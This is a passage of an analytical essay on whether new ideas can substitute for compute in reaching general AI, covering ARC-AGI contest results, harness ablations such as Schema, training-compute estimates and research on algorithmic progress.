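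Other low-compute systems are small neural networks trained from scratch. The best known is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 paper prize. It has about seven million weights and applies the same network repeatedly, revising both its draft answer and a separate internal state. A similar network by Xinwang Chen and colleagues (2026) sets its own number of rounds, which averages about 12. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treats each puzzle as an image to transform into another image. Its network, trained only on ARC data, reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the average human score.

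Most of these methods do far worse when a puzzle combines several rules:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | about 45% | about 8% |
| Vakde | 44% | 7% |
| Liao and Gu | 20% | about 4% |

Xinwang Chen and colleagues list counting, comparison and multi-step composition among their network's remaining weaknesses. Programs should be good at composition, since they can run one operation after another. Small networks that learn from ARC data alone therefore leave a gap for program synthesis to fill.

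One small network has closed part of this gap. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. A year earlier, NVARC's winning system scored 27.64% on hidden puzzles using a pretrained LLM about fifty times as large. Faisal doesn't say what the new model trained on. If a large LLM wrote its practice puzzles, the model benefited indirectly from that LLM's compute. If not, this is the strongest contest result in favour of the sufficiency claim.

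### Counting the inherited compute

An L4 GPU can perform at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Four of them running for twelve hours (43,200 seconds) can therefore supply at most

$$4 \times 1.2 \times 10^{14} \times 43{,}200 \approx 2 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

Real runs use much less, because the processors are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory. Nguyen and Trinh's 27-billion-weight model generates about 21 million tokens in twelve hours. At two operations per weight per token, this comes to about 10¹⁸ operations, or 5% of the maximum.

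Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Frieder and Nguyen and Trinh disagree about the total size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (176 billion and 125 billion weights), but only the active weights matter here, and Nguyen and Trinh put those at six billion. The number of training tokens is an assumption. With 20 trillion, a plausible figure for a recent open LLM, the training compute is

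$$6 \times (6 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

This is about 36,000 times the most computation the contest machine could do in one run, so training the model on that machine would take almost fifty years at full speed. Halving or doubling the assumed number of tokens would change the ratio to 18,000 or 72,000, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption.

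The table applies the same method to other entries. It assumes 20 trillion training tokens for every pretrained LLM and 100 billion for the 76-million-weight model. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| System | Estimated training compute | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | none | 13% |
| Vakde | 10¹⁸ | 7% |
| 76-million-weight model | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 36% |
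| NVARC (2025 winner) | 5 × 10²³ | 24% |
| Frieder | 7 × 10²³ | 87% |
| Nguyen and Trinh, 27-billion-weight model | 3 × 10²⁴ | 44% |

Among the pretrained systems, more training compute does not mean a higher score. NVARC's LLM has only four billion weights, but training it took nearly as much compute as training Frieder's, because it uses all of them for every token. The model trained with the most compute scored half as high as Frieder's system, partly because it runs slowly on the contest machine. Once a system has a pretrained LLM, method and model design evidently matter a great deal.

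The contests can't show whether the best methods would work without an LLM trained with a lot of compute. No entrant has run Frieder's agents on an LLM trained with a hundredth of the compute, and such an LLM might write programs too poor for the agents to repair. Tufa's rise from 1.21% to 72.56% in a few months may reflect this kind of dependence. The June system already wrote and ran Python, and the team attributed its gains to better base models. If the later gains had the same cause, playing by writing code helped little until the base model was good enough. That would support the stronger mixed view, that some ideas have no effect below a certain scale.

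A small lab deciding what to build can reasonably object to counting an LLM's whole training run as compute spent on 240 puzzles. Open weights are free to download, and the same LLM also answers questions and writes software for many other people. But the training run still counts when the question is whether general intelligence requires a lot of compute, since the computation had to happen whoever paid for it. Ndea's case depends on that question, because the company wants to replace the foundations of machine learning.

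The inherited compute is also less expensive than you might guess from the ratio of 36,000. The estimated training run would take about 500,000 hours on a high-end GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which would cost $1 million at $2 an hour. Developing the model surely cost several times more, counting failed runs, reinforcement learning and any larger models that produced training data. But a lab with Ndea's reported funding could pay even $10 million.

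## Experiments that add program search to the same model

Contest entries differ in their models, training and software, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of program search. Experiments that keep the language model fixed and change only the software around it come closer to doing so. In the most striking one, Impossible Research's Schema had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, and the model's score on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 95.35%. But Sol's score almost tripled when OpenAI simply let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and in another experiment Sol reached 96% with a theory of each game written in ordinary text. Program search seems to help, but by much less than the rise in Schema's experiment suggests.

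### How Schema plays a game

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of four steps, which the game LS20 illustrates. The player carries a symbol to a goal, and the symbol must match the goal in shape and colour. The model has to work all this out itself.

First, the model writes code that turns the grid of coloured cells into objects, such as the player, the symbol and the walls. The code also keeps track of facts that the current picture doesn't show. The model then adds rules for what each action does, so that the program *P* can predict the next picture:

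$$(\text{next picture}, \text{next memory}) = P(\text{memory}, \text{picture}, \text{action})$$

Second, the harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions. On the third level of LS20, the program predicted 138 of 139 moves correctly. Its one error was predicting that the symbol would stay orange when it turned blue. The model added a rule for the tile that changes colours, and the new program got all 139 right. Replaying the whole history matters because a repair for one level can easily break a rule that worked on an earlier one.

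Third, the model plans inside the program, where trying out moves doesn't use up any real ones. On the same level, a breadth-first search (all one-move plans, then all two-move plans, and so on) went through 795 distinct situations and found a route of 15 moves.

Finally, the harness carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it discards the rest of the plan and sends the unexpected result back to the model.

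Schema therefore contains two searches. The search for a plan is mechanical and standard. In the search for the program, the LLM writes a candidate, looks at its errors and rewrites it, without enumerating possible programs. The harness supplies the tests, but every idea about the rules comes from the LLM.

### The rerun rule

Impossible Research announced Sol's 95.35% in July 2026, along with 99% for a pair of Claude models, in a passage westurner quoted on Hacker News. Both figures depended on a rerun rule. Sol first played every game at extra-high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. If it scored below 80% on a game, it played that game again at maximum effort, and the company kept the higher score. For the Claude figure, Opus 4.8 made the first attempt and Fable 5 made the second.

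*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study comparing how people and AI systems work out the games, counts nine maximum-effort runs among the 25 in Schema's public results for Sol. At least nine games must therefore have gone badly the first time. The first attempts can't have averaged more than 92.8%, even if the other sixteen were perfect.

This was unfair to the baseline, but it made little difference. In their September paper, Zeng and colleagues dropped the rule and reported 91.8% for Sol at extra-high effort and 96.7% at maximum effort. Fable 5 reached 99.2% and used 57% as many actions as the human reference players.

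A more serious doubt is that the games were public. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that ARC Prize does not accept public scores as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to the public games. Sol's training data ends in February 2026, a month before the games came out, so the model probably hadn't memorised them from the web. But the harness's designers had several months to study them.

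### How much memory explains

The 13.3% baseline is low partly because ARC Prize's standard harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

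OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its products. One retains the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Sol's score rose to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as many tokens, so the gain can't have come from more thinking. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score, and it recommends its API in the same post, but the mechanism is simple and the effect is too large to dismiss easily. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester scored 48%, which makes 38.3% look much better.

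Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, built several versions of an agent on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One version only had to keep a written description of how the game worked. Another also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, keep simplifying it, and check it against every recorded picture. The table shows his results for Sol at maximum effort beside the others.

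| What surrounds GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported by | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | OpenAI | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | OpenAI | 38.3% |
| Codex, with notes and code | Zeng and colleagues | 62.3% |
| Codex, with a written theory of the game | Rodionov | 96.0% |
| Schema | Zeng and colleagues | 96.7% |
| Codex, with a simulator checked against past moves | Rodionov | 98.8% |

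Schema's advantage over the standard harness is 83 points. Memory alone accounts for 25 of them, or 30%. Ordinary Codex accounts for 59% of the advantage, but it gives the model code execution as well as memory. Rodionov's written theory accounts for practically all of the advantage.

Two set-ups differed by 34 points even though both used Codex and the same model, most likely because of the instructions. Rodionov's software sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped, and told it to write down what it believed about the game. If the agent kept failing a level, the software also prompted it to consider what it might have overlooked. Schema also beat ordinary Codex by 34 points, so good instructions might account for much of that advantage too.

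Gains of this kind might also come from extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) addresses this by comparing a harness that stays fixed during play with one whose stored memory the agent can revise and one whose memory and tools it can both revise. The study reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from letting the agent make these changes.

These experiments cast doubt on the need for one permanent program that contains the whole theory of the game, but they don't show that code is unnecessary. Rodionov's text-only agent could still write a short program when it needed one and then throw it away. Strands Agents describes a similar pattern in an agent that scored 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. The agent keeps a complete log of the game and uses code to look things up in it. It wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, about 29 per game. The underlying method, PRO-LONG,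 used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores. According to Faisal, its inventors, Alexis Fox and co-authors, won the 2026 ARC Prize for papers.

### When a permanent program helps

Zeng and colleagues removed the parts of Schema one at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Sol on these games, and the ten games that took people the most actions.

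| Version of Schema | Score on ten hard games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Prose in place of the program | 58.8% |
| Plans continue after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Individual games show why the parts matter. On one level of a game about fitting shapes together, Schema used a program to list the possible arrangements and finished in 279 actions. The prose version kept going back over the rules for how pieces connect and took 1,219. In LS20, a version that didn't stop when something unexpected happened made a 43-move plan that relied on using a refuelling station twice. The station was visibly gone after the first move, but this version made the other 42 moves anyway and ran out of energy.

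These differences are less certain than they look. In the main evaluation, the complete system averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, twelve points higher than in the ablation. The ablation's limit of 2,000 actions per game can hardly explain the gap, because the levels Schema cleared in the main evaluation took fewer than 1,000 actions in every game, including the two it failed to finish. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to chance, and it is about as large as the effect of removing replay or planning.

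Rodionov's main study is useful here because it varies the underlying model too. He ran four versions of his agent with two older OpenAI models, each at two levels of effort:

| Model and effort | Written theory | Adds a simulator | Adds simplification | Adds checks against past moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
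| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a simulator made the agent slightly or clearly worse in three of four settings. With simplification and checks added, the agent did best in all four. Schema's ablation had a similar result. Without the replay of past moves, the program beat prose by less than four points, while the complete system beat prose by fourteen. A program seems useful mainly because it can be tested, and an agent that trusts its program without testing it may just be more confident in its mistakes.

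Of the results in these experiments, the simplification column comes closest to testing the compression argument. After each stretch of play, the software prompted the agent to replace special cases with shared rules. This raised scores by three to eight points in three settings and lowered them by three in the weakest one, perhaps because simplifying a theory before it is roughly right does harm. It also used 1.7 to 2.6 times as many tokens, weighted by price, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra reasoning. Rodionov didn't measure description length, and he asked for simplicity in his prompts without defining it.

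Changing the model mattered more than changing the method. The agent with a written theory gained 38 points between the top row and the bottom one, while the simulator, simplification and checks together added 2 to 13 points within a row. Each figure comes from a single attempt at each game, and one unlucky game can move an average by four points. But all the comparisons between models and effort levels went in the same direction, which is hard to explain by chance.

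### Beyond coloured grids

Zeng and colleagues also tried Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one game, the player has to work out which strings of letters are accepted. After "a" passed, Schema, running on GPT-6 Astra, proposed that a string must end in *a*. When "ba" failed, it proposed that a string must start and end with *a*. Then "ac" passed, so it proposed that a string must contain more *a*'s than *b*'s. It tested this rule on "baa", "abba" and "cad" before answering, then classified all eight test strings correctly.

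Over three runs at medium effort, Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games with Schema and 8.7 with the basic harness. At maximum effort, the figures were 20.3 and 18.0. Longer reasoning evidently provides some of the same benefit as program search, so a model that thinks for longer gains less from Schema. Schema is still preferable on cost, at about $3.40 in tokens per game level cleared across the effort settings, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness.

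MazeBench provides a better case for programs. It is a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms and 100 gems, where a player may need something learned tens of thousands of moves earlier. After 20,673 actions, Schema had found 30 gems and Astra in ordinary Codex had found 23, using a similar number of tokens. Schema's program had about 2,000 lines by then, while a version that kept notes in prose had over 6,000. Schema once planned a 38-move route across an ice maze using a rule about sliding that it had written nearly 25,000 actions earlier, and every move went as predicted.

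One would expect compression to give this advantage, which appears where there is most to remember. But the comparison is based on one long run of each system. Schema finished with 33 gems, also beating the median of 29 among the top 50 human players, but the best of them found 80.

An older example outside games is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, which has language models propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used for decades. Its developers ran ablations on matrix multiplication and on a geometry problem about how many spheres can touch a central one. Results got worse when they removed the evolutionary search, and also when they used only a small language model. That fits the view that ideas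 and compute multiply each other's effects. However, AlphaEvolve requires problems that can be scored automatically, so it didn't have to work out what counts as success, which is much of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3.

### What the ventures' scores add

Start-ups that build on other companies' models have published high scores, but few of those scores come with a proper control. Confluence Labs reported 97.9% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 at $11.77 per puzzle, about 28 times the contest's spending limit. The company's launch statement doesn't give a score for the same models without its solver, so it doesn't show how much the program writing added.

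Poetiq's best-documented result is a score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize, the test's organiser, verified at the end of 2025. Poetiq's system ran on Gemini 3 Pro and cost $30 a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model without such a system, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. Poetiq's system scored 16 points higher at nearly fourteen times the cost, but the two results used different models, so some of the difference may come from the model rather than the method.

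Symbolica's 36% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games started an argument about whether its harness was general. lairv, who opened the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, relayed Symbolica's statement that the harness wasn't specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. He founded a rival, so he isn't neutral, but the prompts are public and anyone can check them.

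His worry is reasonable. Noqta mentions a tuned harness that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. If people put knowledge of the games into the prompts, that knowledge counts as a prior under Chollet's formula, and the system deserves less credit for learning. Such knowledge could also have raised any of the public scores, including Schema's, although Schema's results on DiG-bench and MazeBench make that less likely in its case.

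### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made much of the argument about harnesses look out of date. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games, which developers can't see, using both the standard harness and a new "provider adapter". The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. OpenAI had asked for essentially these two settings in July.

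| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra's score depends heavily on how long it thinks when it uses the standard harness, but hardly at all when it uses the adapter. More thinking also made the test cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions and so fewer model calls. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

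Astra therefore matched Schema's best scores, on hidden games, without a separate workspace for a program or any replay or planning tools. Memory explains nearly everything that a harness could add to Astra, but it doesn't explain the model's own ability. According to a comment in *GPT-6 Astra*, the Hacker News discussion started by kibae, OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% with the same sort of harness. With similar help, the two models would be about 70 points apart, and they were released two months apart.

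By December the pattern had spread to other companies. The figures come from Faisal:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20 points on the standard harness but by only 2.5 with the adapter, so much of the standard score must reflect how well a model copes with losing its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize has a principled reason for its position, arguing that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help with new tasks, as The Decoder reports. But remembering one's own thoughts from one move to the next is a strange thing to count as outside help, since no human tester had to do without it. The adapter score seems the better guide to what these models can do, while the standard score is more useful for comparing them under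 identical conditions.

### The dispute over Astra's symbols

People were most interested in how Astra played. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the reasoning of two earlier models. Rodionov recounts that those models often identified what an action did without fitting it into a correct general rule, or misidentified the game as a familiar one. Astra instead wrote precise rules in its own shorthand, and Chollet also drew attention to this efficient symbolic modelling in comments collected by Latent Space.

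Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and well-known critic of the AI industry, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic models of the world. In "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates such models. He also grants that Astra looks like a genuine advance.

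The best player of these games writes explicit rules, so Marcus has a good point against anyone who thought such rules were obsolete and a large network could rely on intuition. Schema also supports him, since Opus 4.8 played worse when it had to use prose instead of a program.

The opposing reading is that OpenAI got the symbols by training a large neural network, so nobody had to replace neural networks as the foundation. Nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that engineers gave Astra the shorthand, and the Foundation describes it as the model's own. If that is right, a critic could be correct about what intelligent systems need to do but wrong about how to build them. Marcus's prediction that symbols would matter has held up, but that doesn't mean deep learning had hit a wall.

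The two readings are compatible because they concern different claims. Marcus's supports the claim that symbolic models are useful for understanding unfamiliar environments, and perhaps that a system can't do without them. The opposing reading counts against the strict necessity claim, that present methods can't produce such models however much compute they use. Neither reading is evidence about sufficiency. Astra's symbolic modelling costs more than $300 a game, excluding any training, and a cheaper route may or may not exist.

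The result suggests that Ndea is right to want short, explicit models of data, but it also means that a rival can already get something like them from gradient descent. Ndea can no longer argue that neural networks can't do this, and would have to argue that they do it wastefully or unreliably.

Both sides may be reading too much into the shorthand. ARC Prize observed Astra using it but hasn't reported an experiment in which Astra had to play without it, so Astra may not need it. Rodionov's agent with only a written theory did almost as well as the one with a checked simulator, which suggests that a strong model doesn't depend much on any particular notation. However, a carefully written theory may already be symbolic in every way that matters.

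"Scaled training" is also a loose description of what the large labs did. Astra's training data runs to April 2026, a month after ARC-AGI-3 came out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was finished after the games appeared too, and it scored 30.2% on the semi-private set, twenty times as much as Opus 4.8. The Decoder considers targeted practice on similar puzzles a plausible reason, and notes that Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. If Astra had similar practice, its symbols may come as much from well-chosen training tasks as from compute. That would still be deep learning, but the result would be weaker evidence that more compute alone produces symbolic models of anything a system encounters.

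## Historical data and expert opinion on ideas and compute

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement came from new methods, better training data or more compute. Researchers have tried to separate the three for earlier models. Their results suggest that small teams found many important methods with very little compute. But the most valuable of these methods, the design behind today's LLMs, seems to save far more compute in large models than in small ones.

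### How fast methods improve

Researchers can measure progress in methods by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared 231 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and found that this amount halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. A model of a given quality therefore needed roughly a third as much compute each year as the year before. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would then account for about 42% of the growth in effective compute, and physical compute for the rest.

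Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many tests on a single scale and finds somewhat faster progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the share due to methods would rise to 62%, so which factor looks more important depends on the estimate used.

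Ho himself calls the evidence shoddy. There are few models to compare, and developers often keep their training compute secret. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which compounds to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

Some models also benefit from compute used to train other models, which distorts the figures. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute gives an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but DistilBERT could not have existed without the larger model.

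Much of the remaining gain may come from data. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han took one published model-building recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text cut the compute needed to reach a given score twelvefold, while the newest recipe cut it only 3.7-fold. Most of the improvement in the text came from larger web scrapes and better filters, which took ingenuity but are hardly the kind of insight Ndea is looking for.

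Patel and Han warn against concluding that the recipes mattered little. Many changes to model design keep large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't detect. Large models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

### Why some ideas pay off mainly at scale

An idea is scale-dependent if the share of compute it saves changes with the size of the training run. Suppose the error of an old method falls in proportion to *C*⁻ᵃ as compute *C* grows, and the error of a new method falls faster, in proportion to *C*⁻ᵇ. If the two start out equal, the new method needs only *C*^(*a*/*b*) units to match what the old one achieves with *C*. The saving is

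$$\frac{C}{C^{a/b}} = C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If *a*/*b* is three quarters, the new method saves tenfold on a run of 10,000 units and a hundredfold on a run of 100 million. A lab limited to runs of ten units would save less than twofold and might attribute the difference to luck.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern in the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current LLMs. In small experiments, the Transformer reached a modest level of accuracy with about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and a higher level with a twenty-ninth. They extrapolated that the saving was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

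Most of the other changes they tested, such as new ways to adjust the weights, each cut compute less than twofold, and by about the same factor at every scale. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch to the Transformer, cut compute 7.9-fold on small models, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the individual savings.

At 2023 compute budgets, research since the LSTM has reduced the compute needed for training by an estimated factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of this gain, and a better division of compute between model size and training text accounts for another 16%. Both gains depend on scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the same decade of research may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, which is less than the gain from better computer chips.

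This weakens the simple formula for effective compute, *A* × *C*, because *A* can rise when a lab only increases *C*. A developer could use the same Transformer recipe for years on ever larger runs, making no progress over last year's Transformer, and still appear to make rapid progress in methods when compared with an LSTM.

A single idea seems to have contributed more than all the small improvements together, so it is reasonable for Ndea to bet on a rare, large insight. But the labs with the most compute gained the most from that idea.

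The extrapolation is large. Gundlach and colleagues' biggest models had 29 million weights, and the LSTM results stop about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budgets. Ho finds scale dependence plausible but doesn't want to rely on one paper. He also points out that AI improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. The paper concerns neural networks that predict text, and nobody has shown that improvements in program search depend on training compute in the same way.

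### What the discoveries cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open LLMs, by adding up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Measured by hardware instead, about half would have been possible with no more than eight high-end H100 GPUs.

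The published experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One modern GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could repeat them in 28 hours, for about $56 at $2 an hour. The open LLM in Frieder's contest entry is built on the Transformer, but training it took roughly 17,000 times as much computation as those experiments, by the earlier estimate.

These totals leave out failed experiments, earlier research that the papers built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also cover only methods that the developers of open models disclosed. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ operations by 2028. One such project would cost about $1.4 million at the same prices. A lab with Ndea's reported funding could pay for several, but not for the hundreds of failures that might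 come before a success.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network behind Ndea's comparison with 2012, ran on two GPUs and used ideas developed long before there was enough compute to demonstrate them convincingly. Ilya Sutskever, one of its three creators and now head of Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could give only small demonstrations, which convinced nobody.

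The wait was short for the Transformer, which a small team at Google invented in 2017. Sutskever said that no experiment in the paper used more than 64 GPUs, or perhaps two of today's. Patel objected that the design became standard only because people kept testing it with more compute, and Sutskever agreed. So a small lab could have come up with the idea but would have struggled to find out how good it was.

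Reasoning models are a third case. Sutskever doubts that OpenAI's first one, o1, needed an exceptional amount of compute. According to work Ho cites, early reasoning models reached scores on some tests that would otherwise have taken about ten times as much pretraining. Yet Ho suspects that the same training would not have helped a model as small as GPT-2. If so, someone could have tested the idea in 2019 and seen no benefit. This fits the stronger mixed view, in which some ideas don't help until the underlying system is large.

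Sutskever thinks ideas are scarce again and says "there are more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Patel asked how Sutskever's company would recognise the next Transformer among fifty candidates without a frontier lab's compute. Sutskever replied that rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, and that a truly different method doesn't need to be tested at the largest possible scale. That may be true of his company, which had raised $3 billion, but Ndea's reported funding is about a seventieth of that.

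### How well researchers can replace compute

Economists treat research as a production process with two main inputs, people and the compute for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining them:

$$\text{research effort} = \left(\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

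Here *K* is research compute, *L* is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other. Suppose a small lab has as many researchers as a large one but a hundredth of the compute, and the two inputs have equal weight. The formula gives:

| Elasticity σ | Small lab's research effort, compared with the large lab's |
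|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0 | 1% |

If the elasticity is high, researchers can make up for much of the missing compute by thinking carefully about which experiments to run. If it is zero, they spend most of their time waiting for a machine.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the labs bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute readily replaces labour (σ = 2.58). A second version of the model, which counts experiments close to the size of the lab's best models, gives −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and experiments almost perfect complements.

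The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth of what it was, the best models become a hundred times larger, and a lab buys a hundred times as much computation. The first version treats this as a strong response to the lower price. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, and the lab runs as many as before. In the second version, the lab has not cut back on experiments despite the higher price, presumably because its researchers can't do without them.

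The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data but ignores the need to test ideas on larger models as the models grow.

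A program-synthesis lab is closer to the first version if a search method that does better on small puzzles keeps its advantage on hard problems. It is closer to the second if no one can tell whether the method works until it beats frontier models.

### The bitter lesson and program search

The best-known historical argument for compute is the "bitter lesson" from Sutton's 2019 essay, that methods relying on compute eventually outperform those relying on hand-built knowledge. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he traced this pattern back to the 1950s and thought it had become clearer since 2010.

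Supporters of program synthesis can reply that program search is a general method that improves with more compute. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and his first example is the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching very deeply. On this reading, the lesson counts against primitives hand-designed for particular puzzles, but not against searching for programs.

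Unguided program search gains very little from each doubling of compute. A learned guide changes this, and it saves more on longer programs. If the guide reduces fifty choices per step to four, it cuts the search about 156-fold on a two-step program, and each further step multiplies the saving by 12.5. A small lab could measure the saving on short programs with little compute and expect it to grow on longer ones, provided the guide stays as accurate when programs are long and unfamiliar.

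Even if program search scales well, that doesn't support the sufficiency claim, because a method that makes good use of more compute is most valuable to whoever has the most compute.

### Surveys and the case for a low-compute breakthrough

Many researchers agree with Chollet that scaling is not enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

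This supports the necessity claim, but it is dated. Reasoning models were only months old at the time, and respondents may have disagreed about whether they counted as a current approach. Academics also have little access to frontier-scale compute, which might lead them to value ideas more highly. The question also doesn't test whether new ideas are sufficient, because someone who expects AGI to need both new ideas and enormous compute would give the same answer as Chollet.

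Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes one of the most detailed cases for sufficiency. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning algorithm. The whole brain's design has to fit in a small genome, yet people have used their brains to invent farming, science and rockets. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch, and that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take at most thirty person-years.

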